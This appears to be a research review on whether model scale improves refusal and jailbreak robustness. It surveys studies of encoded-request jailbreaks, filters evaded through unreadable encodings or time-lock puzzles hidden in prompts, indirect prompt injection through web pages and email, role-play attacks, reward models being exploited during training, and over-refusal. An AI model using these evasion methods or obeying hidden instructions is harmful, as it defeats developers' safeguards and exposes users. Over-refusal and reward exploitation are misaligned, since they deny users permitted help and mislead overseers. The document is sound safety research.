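GPT-3.5 scored low on encoded requests mostly because it couldn't handle the encoding. Wei and colleagues also gave each model a harmless question under every attack. GPT-3.5 failed it under all seven methods that use the encoding, while GPT-4 answered it correctly under all seven. When both request and answer were in the encoding, GPT-3.5 gave a clear response to only three of the 32 harmful requests and complied with one of those three. GPT-4 complied with 11 of 32. Both rates are about one in three, although three responses are too few to estimate a rate. The whole increase in compliance from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 could come from a rise in $u$, with no change in how readily the model refuses what it understands.

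The better evidence that refusal fails to carry over comes from GPT-4 alone, which complied with 3% of plain requests and 34% of encoded ones. But most of that difference appeared only when the answer also had to be encoded. When only the request was encoded, GPT-4 still refused 88% of the time, or 81% without accompanying instructions. Claude v1.3 complied with 0% of requests when only the request was encoded, 3% when only the answer was, and 38% when both were. So refusal largely carried over to encoded requests, even though OpenAI and Anthropic had probably never trained for them.

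Wei and colleagues take the effect of encoded answers as evidence that the opening of an answer guides refusal. An encoded answer can't begin with the stock phrases that refusals in early chat models depended on. The encoding attack therefore partly exploits the same weakness as the attacks on an answer's opening, which Wei and colleagues used to illustrate competing objectives. The results are also consistent with mismatched generalization, if the models had learned to refuse in plain words but not in encoded text.

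Incapacity doesn't explain every increase. GPT-3.5 understood the request for a particular genre of text and refused it 97% of the time, while GPT-4 complied with 12 of the 32 requests. But the smaller model had the weakness too. When the researchers added a small formatting instruction, GPT-3.5 complied with 53% of the requests and GPT-4 with 50%.

With only two models, the comparison can't show that size caused any of these changes. OpenAI also trained them differently, and reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. The drop in role-play jailbreaks may therefore come from safety training rather than scale. Al Hasan and Biswas's later audit fits this explanation, because they describe scaling as reducing extreme failures without changing a family's basic pattern of refusing and complying.

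Comparing models within a family comes closer to isolating the effect of size. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) found in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* that larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from examples of bad behaviour in a long prompt and so tended to need fewer of them. *Turning Logic Against Itself* (2025) reports that an attack relying on a model's reasoning ability succeeded more often on the larger models in several families, by about 8 to 12 percentage points on average. Each attack uses an ability that scaling improves.

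### Safety-capability parity

Many developers add a separate filter that reads prompts or answers and blocks harmful ones. Because the filter has to check every exchange, it is often smaller and cheaper to run than the model it protects. If the main model can read an encoding that the filter can't, an attacker can send an encoded request and ask for an encoded answer, and the filter will find nothing harmful in either. Upgrading the main model while keeping the old filter makes this more likely, since the new model can read more forms of text.

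Wei and colleagues conclude that a defence may need safety-capability parity, meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. They expect the problem to grow as models learn subtler ways to hide a message, for instance inside ordinary-looking text. Human reviewers may not be able to read such messages without help.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* made the same point in 2025, warning that more capable systems may be easier to attack if their defences don't keep up. For example, an attacker and a model could converse in a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand. The report doesn't describe any test of this example.

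One reply is that a weak filter could block anything it can't read. This would stop the encoding attack, but it would also block harmless encoded text, which programmers use often. The filter would still miss a harmful message that looks harmless.

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that a prompt can carry a harmful instruction that the main model can read but a much faster filter can't detect. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to open. The attacker locks the instruction inside a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the apparently random word choices of an ordinary prompt. The main model has enough computing time to open the puzzle and follow the instruction. The filter doesn't, and it can't distinguish the prompt from innocent ones, so blocking such prompts would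 mean blocking innocent ones about as often.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure and that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide one. More importantly, it shows only that at least one possible model can defeat every filter that runs much faster than the model does. The model in the proof decodes hidden puzzles and follows the instructions inside, and nobody has shown that ordinary chat models do this. Ball and colleagues concede that this behaviour is contrived, but argue that in cryptography, weaknesses that looked artificial have often led to real attacks. They also question the value of a filter as powerful as the main model, since developers would then have to make the filter itself safe.

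A filter that checks a model's answers can provably fail to catch harmful ones even when it has more computing power than the model. The proof uses a specially constructed standard of harm, under which harmful answers look just like safe ones. It suggests that parity, at least in computing power, may be necessary but not sufficient.

Refusal training is also a safety mechanism, but it changes the main model itself, so a gap in reading ability can't explain its failures. GPT-4 could read the encoded requests it answered. To reach parity, developers would have to make refusal generalize as broadly as the model's other abilities.

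### Whether refusal carries over to images

*The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) defines success strictly. A model that responds safely to one version of a request must also respond safely to every other version with the same meaning, whether the request is in another language, in an image or spread over several messages. No current evidence suggests that models meet this standard.

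Images provide a good test because developers often build vision models by adding image input to a language model that already has refusal training. *MMAligner* (2026) compared text requests with equivalent requests that included images. Adding images lowered the refusal rate for unsafe requests by an average of 31.61% across four open models.

The fall does not seem to have happened mainly because the images hid the harmful intent. The researchers found that when the models did not refuse, between 83.05% and 97.67% of their answers, depending on the model, addressed the unsafe intent. The models usually interpreted the request correctly and answered it anyway, as mismatched generalization predicts.

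Yet some of what a model learns about refusing in text is also available for images, even if the model doesn't use it reliably. Researchers can find a "refusal direction" in a model by subtracting its average internal activity on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. Strengthening activity in this direction makes the model more likely to refuse. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) found that directions computed from text also worked on images and video. How well they worked varied between models, and without a correction they made models refuse safe inputs.

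*MMAligner* and the work on refusal directions examine transfer between media, not the effect of size, so they don't show whether larger models do better. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, reports that safety is not strictly correlated with parameter count and depends mainly on developers' training methods and policies.

### Whether refusal carries over better between languages in larger models

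The best recent evidence on size comes from multilingual tests, in which researchers give translations of the same requests to a small and a large model from one family. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) did this in up to 60 languages in *How I Aligned Your Model*, using two sets of harmful requests and matched harmless ones. The 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus, an open model, complied with 10.1% of the translated harmful requests in the first set and 10.5% in the second. The 70-billion-parameter version complied with 13.0% and 14.2%. In English, the larger model complied as often as the smaller one on the first set and slightly less often on the second.

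The larger Apertus also refused fewer harmless requests than the smaller one, 5.3% against 10.2% on the first set and 7.5% against 12.2% on the second. The larger model may therefore have complied with more harmful requests partly because it refuses less in general. The result also depended on wording. When the researchers replaced generic terms in the first set with local people, groups or events, the larger model complied with 6.0% of harmful requests and the smaller one with 12.2%.

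Differences between model families were larger. Qwen3.5-27B complied with less than 1% of the translated requests in both sets, despite having fewer than half the parameters of the larger Apertus. Olmo-3.1-32B complied with none of the English requests in the first set but 13.7% of the translated ones. Llama-3.3-70B complied more often in English (13.0%) than in translation (5.3%), so models aren't always safest in English.

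In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) came closer to a controlled experiment. They started with 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models from which other developers had removed most of the refusal behaviour. They then retrained both sizes to refuse, using direct preference optimization on the same pairs of refusals and harmful answers. They trained one version of each model on pairs in English only, and others on pairs in six widely used European languages, or in those six plus Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. The table shows the attack success rate in the last six languages, which the researchers class as lower-resource because they have less training text.

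| Model | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's original chat model | 18.49% | 4.42% |
| After removal of refusals | 58.99% | 68.69% |
| Retrained in English only | 3.29% | 9.06% |
| Retrained in six higher-resource languages | 3.85% | 5.18% |
| Retrained in all 12 languages | 5.98% | 0.77% |

With English-only training, refusal carried over to other languages less well in the larger model. The 70-billion-parameter model complied with 0.05% of harmful requests in English but 19.80% in Slovenian, compared with 0.94% and 2.09% for the smaller model. With training in all 12 languages, the larger model was much safer than the smaller one. Both results would be expected if a larger model has more abilities for safety training to cover and also learns more from safety data that covers them.

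But the small model's good result may partly reflect poor language skills, much as GPT-3.5's did with encoded text. After English-only training, it often answered in a different language from the question's. The share of answers in the right language dropped by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. If it switched to English, it was answering in the language in which it had just learned to refuse. The larger model almost always answered in the question's language.

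The benefit of training on more languages is also hard to separate from the benefit of training on more examples. The 12-language set had 34,668 examples, 12 times as many as the English set. Every example taught the model to refuse, and the researchers checked general knowledge and fluency but not over-refusal. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the model refusing more requests in general, including harmless ones.

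Meta's original chat models show the opposite pattern from the English-only result. The larger model complied with slightly more harmful requests than the smaller one in English (3.29% versus 0.60%) but far fewer in the lower-resource languages (4.42% versus 18.49%). Krasnodębska and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5's safety worsened more outside the major languages at 7 billion parameters than at 14 billion. They didn't control the safety training of these released models, but the results show that a larger model doesn't always have a wider gap.

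Safety data may not have to cover every language. Neuwinger and colleagues trained several models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on safety data in many languages, and found that attack success fell nearly as much in languages missing from the data as in those included. They didn't repeat the training on larger models, so the result doesn't show whether size helps. The training also made some models refuse harmless requests more often, and a further round of preference training only partly reversed the increase.

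Refusal spreads across languages only to a limited extent. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that refusal directions taken from languages with at least partial safety training worked broadly in other languages. Directions taken from languages in which the model rarely refused did not reliably change its behaviour in any language. Safety training may also reduce usefulness more for people who use the less protected languages. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared models before and after safety training in English and five other languages, using harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. In most of the non-English cases, safety training reduced the usefulness of answers more than it did in English, and in many of those cases it also gave less protection.

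## The argument that larger models learn safety better

When Krasnodębska and colleagues retrained two Llama models on the same refusals in 12 languages, the larger one ended up much safer. Optimists about scaling see this as the normal pattern, because refusing well is a skill. A model has to work out what the user wants, judge whether granting it would cause harm, and tell a dangerous request from a harmless one in similar words. Larger models do better at most tasks that need this kind of understanding, so they should draw finer distinctions between requests and learn more from each safety example.

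Larger models also seem to lose less of their ability in safety training. Bai and colleagues cite earlier findings that larger models fine-tune more effectively and forget much less of what they learned earlier. Their own results fit these findings. Training with human feedback lowered their small models' scores on a range of standard language tests. Their 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved on tests without worked examples and scored about the same on tests with them. If safety training does little harm to a large model's other abilities, its developer can do more of it.

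The argument is that the same safety data is more effective in a larger model, not that size alone makes a model refuse. A fair test therefore requires holding the data fixed while increasing model size.

### Two goals in one preference model

Bai and colleagues tested preference models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times the size of the last. They trained each model on 42,000 human comparisons and varied the mix in steps of 10%, from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data.

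The worse-than-chance results came from the two extremes, where one goal was missing from the data. A model that had learned nothing about harmlessness would be right half the time, so one that does worse must have learned to prefer the wrong answers. A preference model trained only on helpfulness favours the answer that does more for the user, which is often the wrong choice when the request is harmful.

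With mixed data, larger models were more accurate on both goals at once. They also depended less on the proportions. Their average accuracy rose steeply as soon as the data contained a little of each goal and then stayed nearly flat, whereas smaller models had a more distinct peak near an even mix. In a second experiment, Bai and colleagues kept the data the same and changed how heavily mistakes about harmlessness counted:

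$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{helpfulness}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmlessness}}$$

Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model and by 1.5% in the largest.

Bai and colleagues suggest that a preference model may first classify the request and then apply the standard that fits it. Larger models may be better at being both helpful and harmless because they better distinguish reasonable requests from harmful ones.

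This is the most direct reply to the competing-objectives argument, because it addresses the conflict between obeying and refusing within the reward itself. Bai and colleagues used a KL penalty with a weight of only 0.001, which they thought might be unnecessary, and their objective had no pretraining term. Nearly all of the conflict in their training was therefore between the two human preferences they measured. If a preference model can identify which standard applies, it can score refusals higher on harmful requests and helpful answers higher on harmless ones, which makes the reward gap in the formula for the best policy positive for harmful requests and negative for harmless ones. The objective still contains both goals, but they no longer conflict over the same request.

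The reply is weaker against jailbreaks. Accuracy on held-out comparisons averages over the kinds of conversation in the data, while an attacker looks for the inputs on which the model fails. Wei and colleagues' attacks also put a harmless-looking instruction and a harmful request in the same prompt, so both standards seem to apply. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their preference models are not robust to adversarial inputs. In one example, the models strongly preferred a fluent account of US elections with subtle errors to an honest "I don't know".

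A chat model in training can exploit such mistakes too. To measure this, Bai and colleagues split their data in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. They then trained chat models to score highly on one preference model and evaluated them with the other. The two scores agreed at first and later diverged, which suggests the chat models were learning to exploit quirks of the preference model that supplied their reward. Larger preference models were harder to exploit, but they didn't eliminate the problem.

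Size also didn't prevent over-refusal. The overcautious models that recommended therapy came from an early stage of the same project. Bai and colleagues illustrate the cause with a 52-billion-parameter chat model and a preference model of the same size. The chat model's harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores could still improve. Training had pushed refusal too far, which they partly fixed by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning.

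### The same conflict in smaller reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, used the data Bai and colleagues released and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They used six small pretrained models, three sizes of SmolLM2 and three of GPT-2. They trained three reward models from each, one on helpfulness, one on harmlessness and one on both, and repeated this with three random seeds, for 54 reward models in all.

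They then asked how much of what the single-goal models had learned survived in the mixed model. Let $C_H$, $C_S$ and $C_{HS}$ be the sets of test items that the helpful, harmless and mixed models judge correctly. Their measure, called retention, is

$$\frac{|C_{HS}\cap(C_H\cup C_S)|}{|C_H\cup C_S|}$$

On average, the mixed models retained about 57% on helpfulness tests and 62% on harmlessness tests. Retention was high on simple instruction following and refusing offensive requests, and low on tests designed to catch answers that only look helpful.

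These averages make mixed training look worse than it is, because the denominator counts every item that either single-goal model gets right. Those two models often have opposite biases. XSTest is a set of prompts that look dangerous, though some are harmless. On it, the model trained only for harmlessness made the right choice for 99% of the prompts that call for refusal and 6% of those that call for an answer, while the model trained only for helpfulness scored 12% and 91%. At least one of them is right on nearly every prompt, but neither can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. The mixed model, which scored 86% and 64%, can do so to some extent.

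Plain accuracy shows the effect of mixing the data more clearly. On the helpfulness tests, the mixed models averaged 50.3%, only slightly below the helpful models' 51.3%. Accuracy fell much more on some refusal tests. On one set of dangerous requests, it was 96% for the harmless models and 42% for the mixed ones.

Tanwar and Atanasova trace the conflict to individual neurons, the network's computing units. They picked out the neurons most active on each goal's data and found that the helpful and harmless models shared about half of them, compared with 30% by chance. Switching off these shared neurons in the mixed model reduced accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons specific to one goal changed accuracy by about one point at most.

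The researchers tested whether the shared neurons served both goals or made them conflict by copying those neurons' activity from each single-goal model into the mixed one. They scored each test +1 if both copies changed the results in the same direction and −1 if they changed them in opposite directions. The average on harmlessness tests was −0.5, compared with +0.375 for randomly chosen neurons, which points to a real conflict. The average on helpfulness tests was −0.04, too close to zero to show much.

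The largest reward model in this work has 1.7 billion parameters, about one thirtieth as many as Bai and colleagues' largest. Tanwar and Atanasova present their main results as averages over all six models, but their appendix gives results for each size. The second column of the table below shows how far the mixed model's accuracy on held-out human comparisons falls below the average of the two single-goal models. The other columns also describe the mixed model.

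| Starting model | Accuracy lost by mixing | Retention on harmlessness tests | XSTest, should refuse | XSTest, should answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135 million | 6.0 points | 53% | 70% | 66% |
| SmolLM2, 360 million | 4.0 points | 65% | 90% | 67% |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 1.0 point | 73% | 98% | 68% |
| GPT-2 small | 4.8 points | 59% | 81% | 63% |
| GPT-2 medium | 3.5 points | 64% | 90% | 60% |
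| GPT-2 large | 5.9 points | 61% | 88% | 60% |

In SmolLM2, the performance loss from mixing the goals nearly disappears as the model grows. The larger models favour refusal much more often when it is right, and they are no worse at recognizing harmless prompts. This matches what Bai and colleagues found, though these models are much smaller and the tests are newer. GPT-2 shows no steady trend, since the medium version does better than the small one but the large version does worse than the medium. Results for the mixed version of GPT-2 large also varied far more between random seeds than those for any other model, so unstable training may have hidden a benefit of size.

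The details of this work partly support the argument that larger models learn safety better, even though its averages seem to count against it. A larger network might have more capacity to keep the two goals separate, which would explain the trend in SmolLM2. Tanwar and Atanasova's analysis of shared neurons doesn't compare model sizes, so it can't confirm that explanation.

### Recognizing harm from a few examples

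Bai and colleagues also tested how well models of different sizes could detect harmful requests with little or no safety data. They recorded a model's internal activity on ordinary helpful requests, then measured how far its activity on each new request was from the usual pattern. They scored detection by the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request looks more unusual than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

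Detection improved with model size. Without any harmful examples, the 52-billion-parameter model scored highest, at about 0.85. With ten harmful examples, its score rose to 0.94. The 13-million-parameter model scored 0.86 with ten examples, about the same as the model 4,000 times its size scored with none.

The larger model was better with the same ten examples, which fits the optimistic case. But a tiny amount of relevant data helped about as much as an enormous increase in size. A developer who scales up a model without extending its safety data would miss most of this gain. The test also used ordinary harmful requests, so it doesn't show how well a large model would detect a harmful request that an attacker had disguised as a normal one.

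### Attacks on models of three sizes

A chat model can still comply with a request that its preference model would score as harmful. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) tested chat models directly in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. In this Anthropic study, 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get harmful responses from models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. The workers were randomly assigned to models and didn't know which one they were attacking. At each turn, they saw two replies and picked the more harmful one.

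There were four types of model at each size:

- The plain model had one example conversation in its prompt and no safety measures.
- The prompted model had 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation.
- The rejection-sampling model wrote 16 replies each time, and a preference model picked the two least harmful.
- The last type had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, with the same kind of preference model supplying the reward.

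The models trained by reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they got larger, while the other three types showed no trend. The lack of a trend in plain and prompted models fits the view that scale makes safety training more effective but does little on its own.

However, a preference model assigned the harmlessness scores behind that result. Reinforcement learning had trained the chat models to earn high scores from such a preference model, so a high score may partly reflect how well they learned to produce what it rewards. Ganguli and colleagues also asked the workers to rate the success of their own attacks from 0 to 4. Those ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type of model.

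The workers' ratings are not a reliable check either. When three reviewers rated a sample of 1,000 conversations, their agreement with each other and with the original worker was only 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That much disagreement could easily hide a modest effect of model size. Whether larger models appear to resist attack better therefore depends on which of two flawed measures one trusts.

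Comparing three model sizes can show whether a score rises across the range tested, here a factor of about 19. With more than 2,000 attacks on the reinforcement-learning model at each size, chance differences between attacks should mostly average out. Ganguli and colleagues also checked that differences in the workers' skill didn't explain the result, which mattered because about 50 people made some 80% of the attacks.

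But three data points can't show whether the improvement would continue, level off or reverse in larger models. Testing the same models with more attacks also wouldn't show how much of the difference comes from chance in training. The preference model grew along with the chat model, so the chat model's size wasn't the only thing that varied. Most of the training comparisons used answers from 52-billion-parameter models, which differ from small models' answers. Bai and colleagues thought this might have made the small models harder to train. If so, part of the trend reflects that disadvantage.

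Models with rejection sampling were the hardest to attack overall. Their harmlessness scores didn't depend on size, and by this measure a 2.7-billion-parameter model with rejection sampling was about as safe as a 52-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning. This may be partly because the rejection-sampling models tended to be evasive. The study didn't measure over-refusal.

The workers also missed an important weakness. In informal tests, the researchers found that the reinforcement-learning model would produce harmful output when they asked it to play a malicious character. They describe this as exploiting the model's helpfulness, which Wei and colleagues later called competing objectives. The released data contains no attacks of this kind, so a rising average score on it doesn't show whether larger models resist them.

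### Reasoning for longer as another kind of scale

Rejection sampling uses extra inference compute to improve safety, because the model writes 16 replies to produce one turn. Reasoning models use the extra compute for a chain of thought instead. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes the hope that if reasoning helps with difficult problems, it may also help a model deliberate about safety before it responds.

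In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether reasoning for longer made two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, more robust to attacks. They did not train the models against the attacks or tell them what to expect. They were much more hopeful about longer reasoning than about more pretraining compute, which in their view had brought limited improvements in robustness, if any, without adversarial training.

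Longer reasoning worked best when the rule was clear. In one set of tests, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked passage, which the attacker could fill with anything. For a given amount of effort by the attacker, the attacker's success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most tests where a web page contained hidden instructions. Longer reasoning also made the models more resistant to a collection of 35 known jailbreaks, even when judged only by the worst tenth of responses to each harmful request.

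In some of the mathematics tests, the attack's success rate first rose and then fell as the model reasoned more. With very little reasoning, the model couldn't work out what the attacker wanted. This resembles GPT-3.5's apparent safety against encoded requests. An increase in ability first made the attack possible, and only a further increase made it fail.

Zaremba and colleagues also had 40 human testers attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. The testers collected 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers then tried these prompts at the other levels.

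| Level of reasoning | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The testers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest reasoning level as at the lowest. Each average rests on only 20 successes, so the small differences among the middle levels mean little. Prompts found elsewhere worked less often as reasoning increased, but some still worked at the highest level, and the rate barely changed over the top three levels.

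Longer reasoning didn't help when an automated attacker could keep rewriting a harmful request. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning, often by removing the signs of harmful intent and asking for information that also has legitimate uses. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the grader and the model's policies, since answering the rewritten request might not violate those policies. More reasoning time helps a model apply a policy, but if the policy is ambiguous, the model can still give the attacker useful information.

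Open models show a similar split. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) varied the length of reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens in 12 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. With more reasoning, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of planted instructions to ignoring about 75%, in a test where the prompt explicitly told it not to follow them. Results on plain harmful requests changed little, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them however long it reasoned. Latif and colleagues had found slightly more unsafe answers with Qwen3's reasoning mode on, so the effect on ordinary refusals seems to be small and may go either way.

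These results cover only the final answer. If the user can also read the reasoning, a longer chain gives the model more chances to write something harmful before refusing. Wu and colleagues point out that a small risk at each token adds up over a long chain, as an attacker's small chance of success does over repeated attacks. When they judged the reasoning instead of the answer, safety on harmful requests fell by 20% to 40% as the chains grew longer. Many developers of closed models hide the reasoning, but users of open models can read it.

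Reasoning helps more when the harm is difficult to see. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested GPT-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on harmful aims that it had to piece together from information scattered through a long text. Averaged over texts of different lengths, the share of safe responses was 27.0% with low reasoning effort, 64.6% with medium and 80.4% with high. The improvement was greatest for the aims that took the most inference to reconstruct. These results are the clearest support for the claim that a more capable model can refuse better because it understands more of what the user intends. However, going from medium to high effort brought a smaller improvement than going from low to medium, even though it more than doubled the length of the reasoning, and about a fifth of the responses were still unsafe.

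Zaremba and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often when a model reasoned for unusually long at a given setting, apparently because it was stuck in an unproductive loop. An attacker can also try to make the model reason less. This worked well on o1-mini but less well on the larger o1-preview, although the researchers tried only one version of the attack.

The benefit also depends on what earlier training covered. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) studied models that read both images and text. They start from a weak result by Zaremba and colleagues, in which the largest amount of reasoning tested reduced the success rate of attacks using altered images only from 46% to 39%. They suggest that reasoning about a rule can't help if the attack has already disrupted the model's ability to follow instructions.

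The researchers tested this by telling models to ignore the text in an image while an attacker adjusted the pixels to make the models repeat that text. The instruction made the attack much harder on a model with extensive adversarial training but didn't protect a similar model without any. In another test, a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model gained little from longer reasoning until the researchers retrained its image-processing component to withstand altered images. Differences in model size didn't explain the results. The attacks caused wrong descriptions and classifications rather than harmful answers, but the finding resembles mismatched generalization in that the model can apply a rule only to inputs on which its training lets it follow instructions.

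General reasoning ability doesn't seem to be enough to keep models safe with text either. In *REFLECTOR* (2026), several reasoning models that did well on mathematics problems became much less safe under two automated jailbreak methods. The researchers' own model did better after they trained it to check its answer for harm as it wrote, starting with only 1,500 examples. They were promoting their own method, but the comparison suggests that reasoning protects a model more when it has been trained to reason about safety.

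## The argument that safety effort matters more than model size

Bai and colleagues' detection test suggested that a little relevant safety data can make up for a large difference in model size. Some researchers who attack leading models professionally take a similar view of safety in general, that a developer's work on safety matters more than the size of the model.

The main proponent is the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation that has studied more than 30 leading systems since 2023. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025) recalled that researchers had at first expected slightly smarter models to understand a situation well enough to stop giving out harmful information. After two years of attacking models for the Institute, Davies had not seen evidence that better understanding was the main reason models had become harder to break. Davies credited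 targeted investment by companies, for instance in extra training or separate classifiers that flag harmful exchanges.

### The time it takes to break a system

The Institute's testers have found a universal jailbreak for every system they have tested, meaning one that works across a wide range of harmful requests to that system. The jailbroken systems gave forbidden information about as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards would. Because counting broken systems would show no progress, the Institute compares how long its experts needed to break each one.

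| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| One model, two kinds of harmful request | 10 minutes (other harm) | about 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Recent models from different developers | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

In the first comparison, testers broke the easier system using a publicly known weakness, but they needed a new jailbreak for the harder one. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a press release from December 2025, presents this as a 40-fold improvement between model generations, which is generous given that it rests on two measurements. The Institute did not name the systems, so outsiders can't tell whether one developer made both or which was larger. Davies calls attack time a rough metric. It depends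 on one team's skill and on which attacks are already circulating.

The second comparison is more informative because it involves only one model, so size and general ability can't explain the 30-fold difference in attack time between the two kinds of request. Davies attributes the difference to companies' dedicated work on a narrow set of requests. The subject of the requests may also explain part of it. The Institute notes that a category with few legitimate uses is easier to defend, since a developer can block more of it without turning away honest users.

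These times also apply to whole systems, including any filters around the model, so a company can make an attack take hours longer without changing how the model itself responds. The comparison therefore supports a claim about safety effort in general better than one about refusal training. It also does not show whether a larger model with the same safeguards would have been harder to break.

### Capability and robustness in a public competition

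To test whether more capable models resist attack better, the Institute used results from a competition that it sponsored with several AI companies. The security company Gray Swan ran the competition in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make AI agents break their rules, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. The agents ran on 22 leading models, whose names the organisers hid from participants. They worked in 44 simulated settings with tools such as shopping systems or medical records. Participants tried to make them leak private data, adopt harmful goals, produce prohibited content or take forbidden actions.

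The researchers then built a fixed test of 4,700 successful attacks, taking up to five for each combination of model and setting. They ran it on 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition. The Institute compared the attacks' average success rate on each model with the model's score on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, and found an R² of 0.097.

R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with another accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Here it is 0.097, so models' science scores on GPQA account for slightly less than 10% of the variation in attack success rates.

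The corresponding correlation is about 0.31, so more capable models tend to be somewhat more robust. Davies acknowledges this trend but considers it small next to a 40-fold increase in attack time. The estimate is also imprecise. If the plot covers all 19 models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.17 to 0.67, which is consistent with either no benefit from capability or a fairly large one.

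Zou and colleagues call the correlation non-negligible, but they find little consistency across individual models. The closest they come to comparing sizes is with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. They describe GPT-4.5 as ten times larger and much more capable, but it was not correspondingly harder to attack. Two smaller OpenAI models, o3-mini and o4-mini, had similar capabilities but very different attack success rates.

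The choice of attacks may have distorted the correlation. The test included attacks that participants had developed against most of the tested models, but none developed against the others, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which gave those models an advantage. Since they were also among the more capable models, the test may have made capability look more protective than it is.

A more basic problem is that the competition measured more than refusal. Many attacks were indirect prompt injections, in which the attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. These succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks made directly in the chat. An agent that obeys a hidden instruction has failed to notice who gave it, which can happen even when the requested action would be harmless in another setting, and refusal training doesn't necessarily address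 this. The R² of 0.097 combines both kinds of failure, so it is only indirect evidence about refusals.

Gray Swan's next large competition gave almost the same correlation. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 people on 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to cause a harmful action and also keep the agent's final answer from revealing it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation between GPQA scores and attack success was −0.31, which could easily be due to chance with so few models (p = 0.3). But similar correlations in two competitions with mostly different models make a modest benefit from capability more believable than either result does alone.

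The benefit of greater capability is too small to determine which models are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training recipe matter more than its capability.

They also found that robust models still share weaknesses with the others. The 44 attacks in their test set that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had worked on the much weaker Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus. Whatever Anthropic did seems to have stopped the simpler attacks but left some that work on almost every model. In the competition, the number of successful attacks on each model, including Opus, rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running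 out of ideas.

### A trend hidden by differences between developers

A weak correlation across many companies' models can hide a strong trend within each company's models. Suppose one developer's models score 50, 60 and 70 on a benchmark, and attacks on them succeed 7%, 4% and 1% of the time. Another developer does less safety work, and its models score 70, 80 and 90, with attacks succeeding 11%, 8% and 5% of the time. In both families, the attack success rate falls by three percentage points for every ten-point gain on the benchmark. Yet R² across all six models is zero, because the more capable family is also less protected.

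Something like this may have happened in the second competition. Among Anthropic's models, attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% on the more capable Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% on Opus 4.5, the most capable of the three. Of these, only Haiku ran with its reasoning mode on. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on Kimi K2, 35% worked without reasoning and 30% with it. If reasoning also helped Haiku resist attacks, the gap between it and Opus would have been wider under equal conditions.

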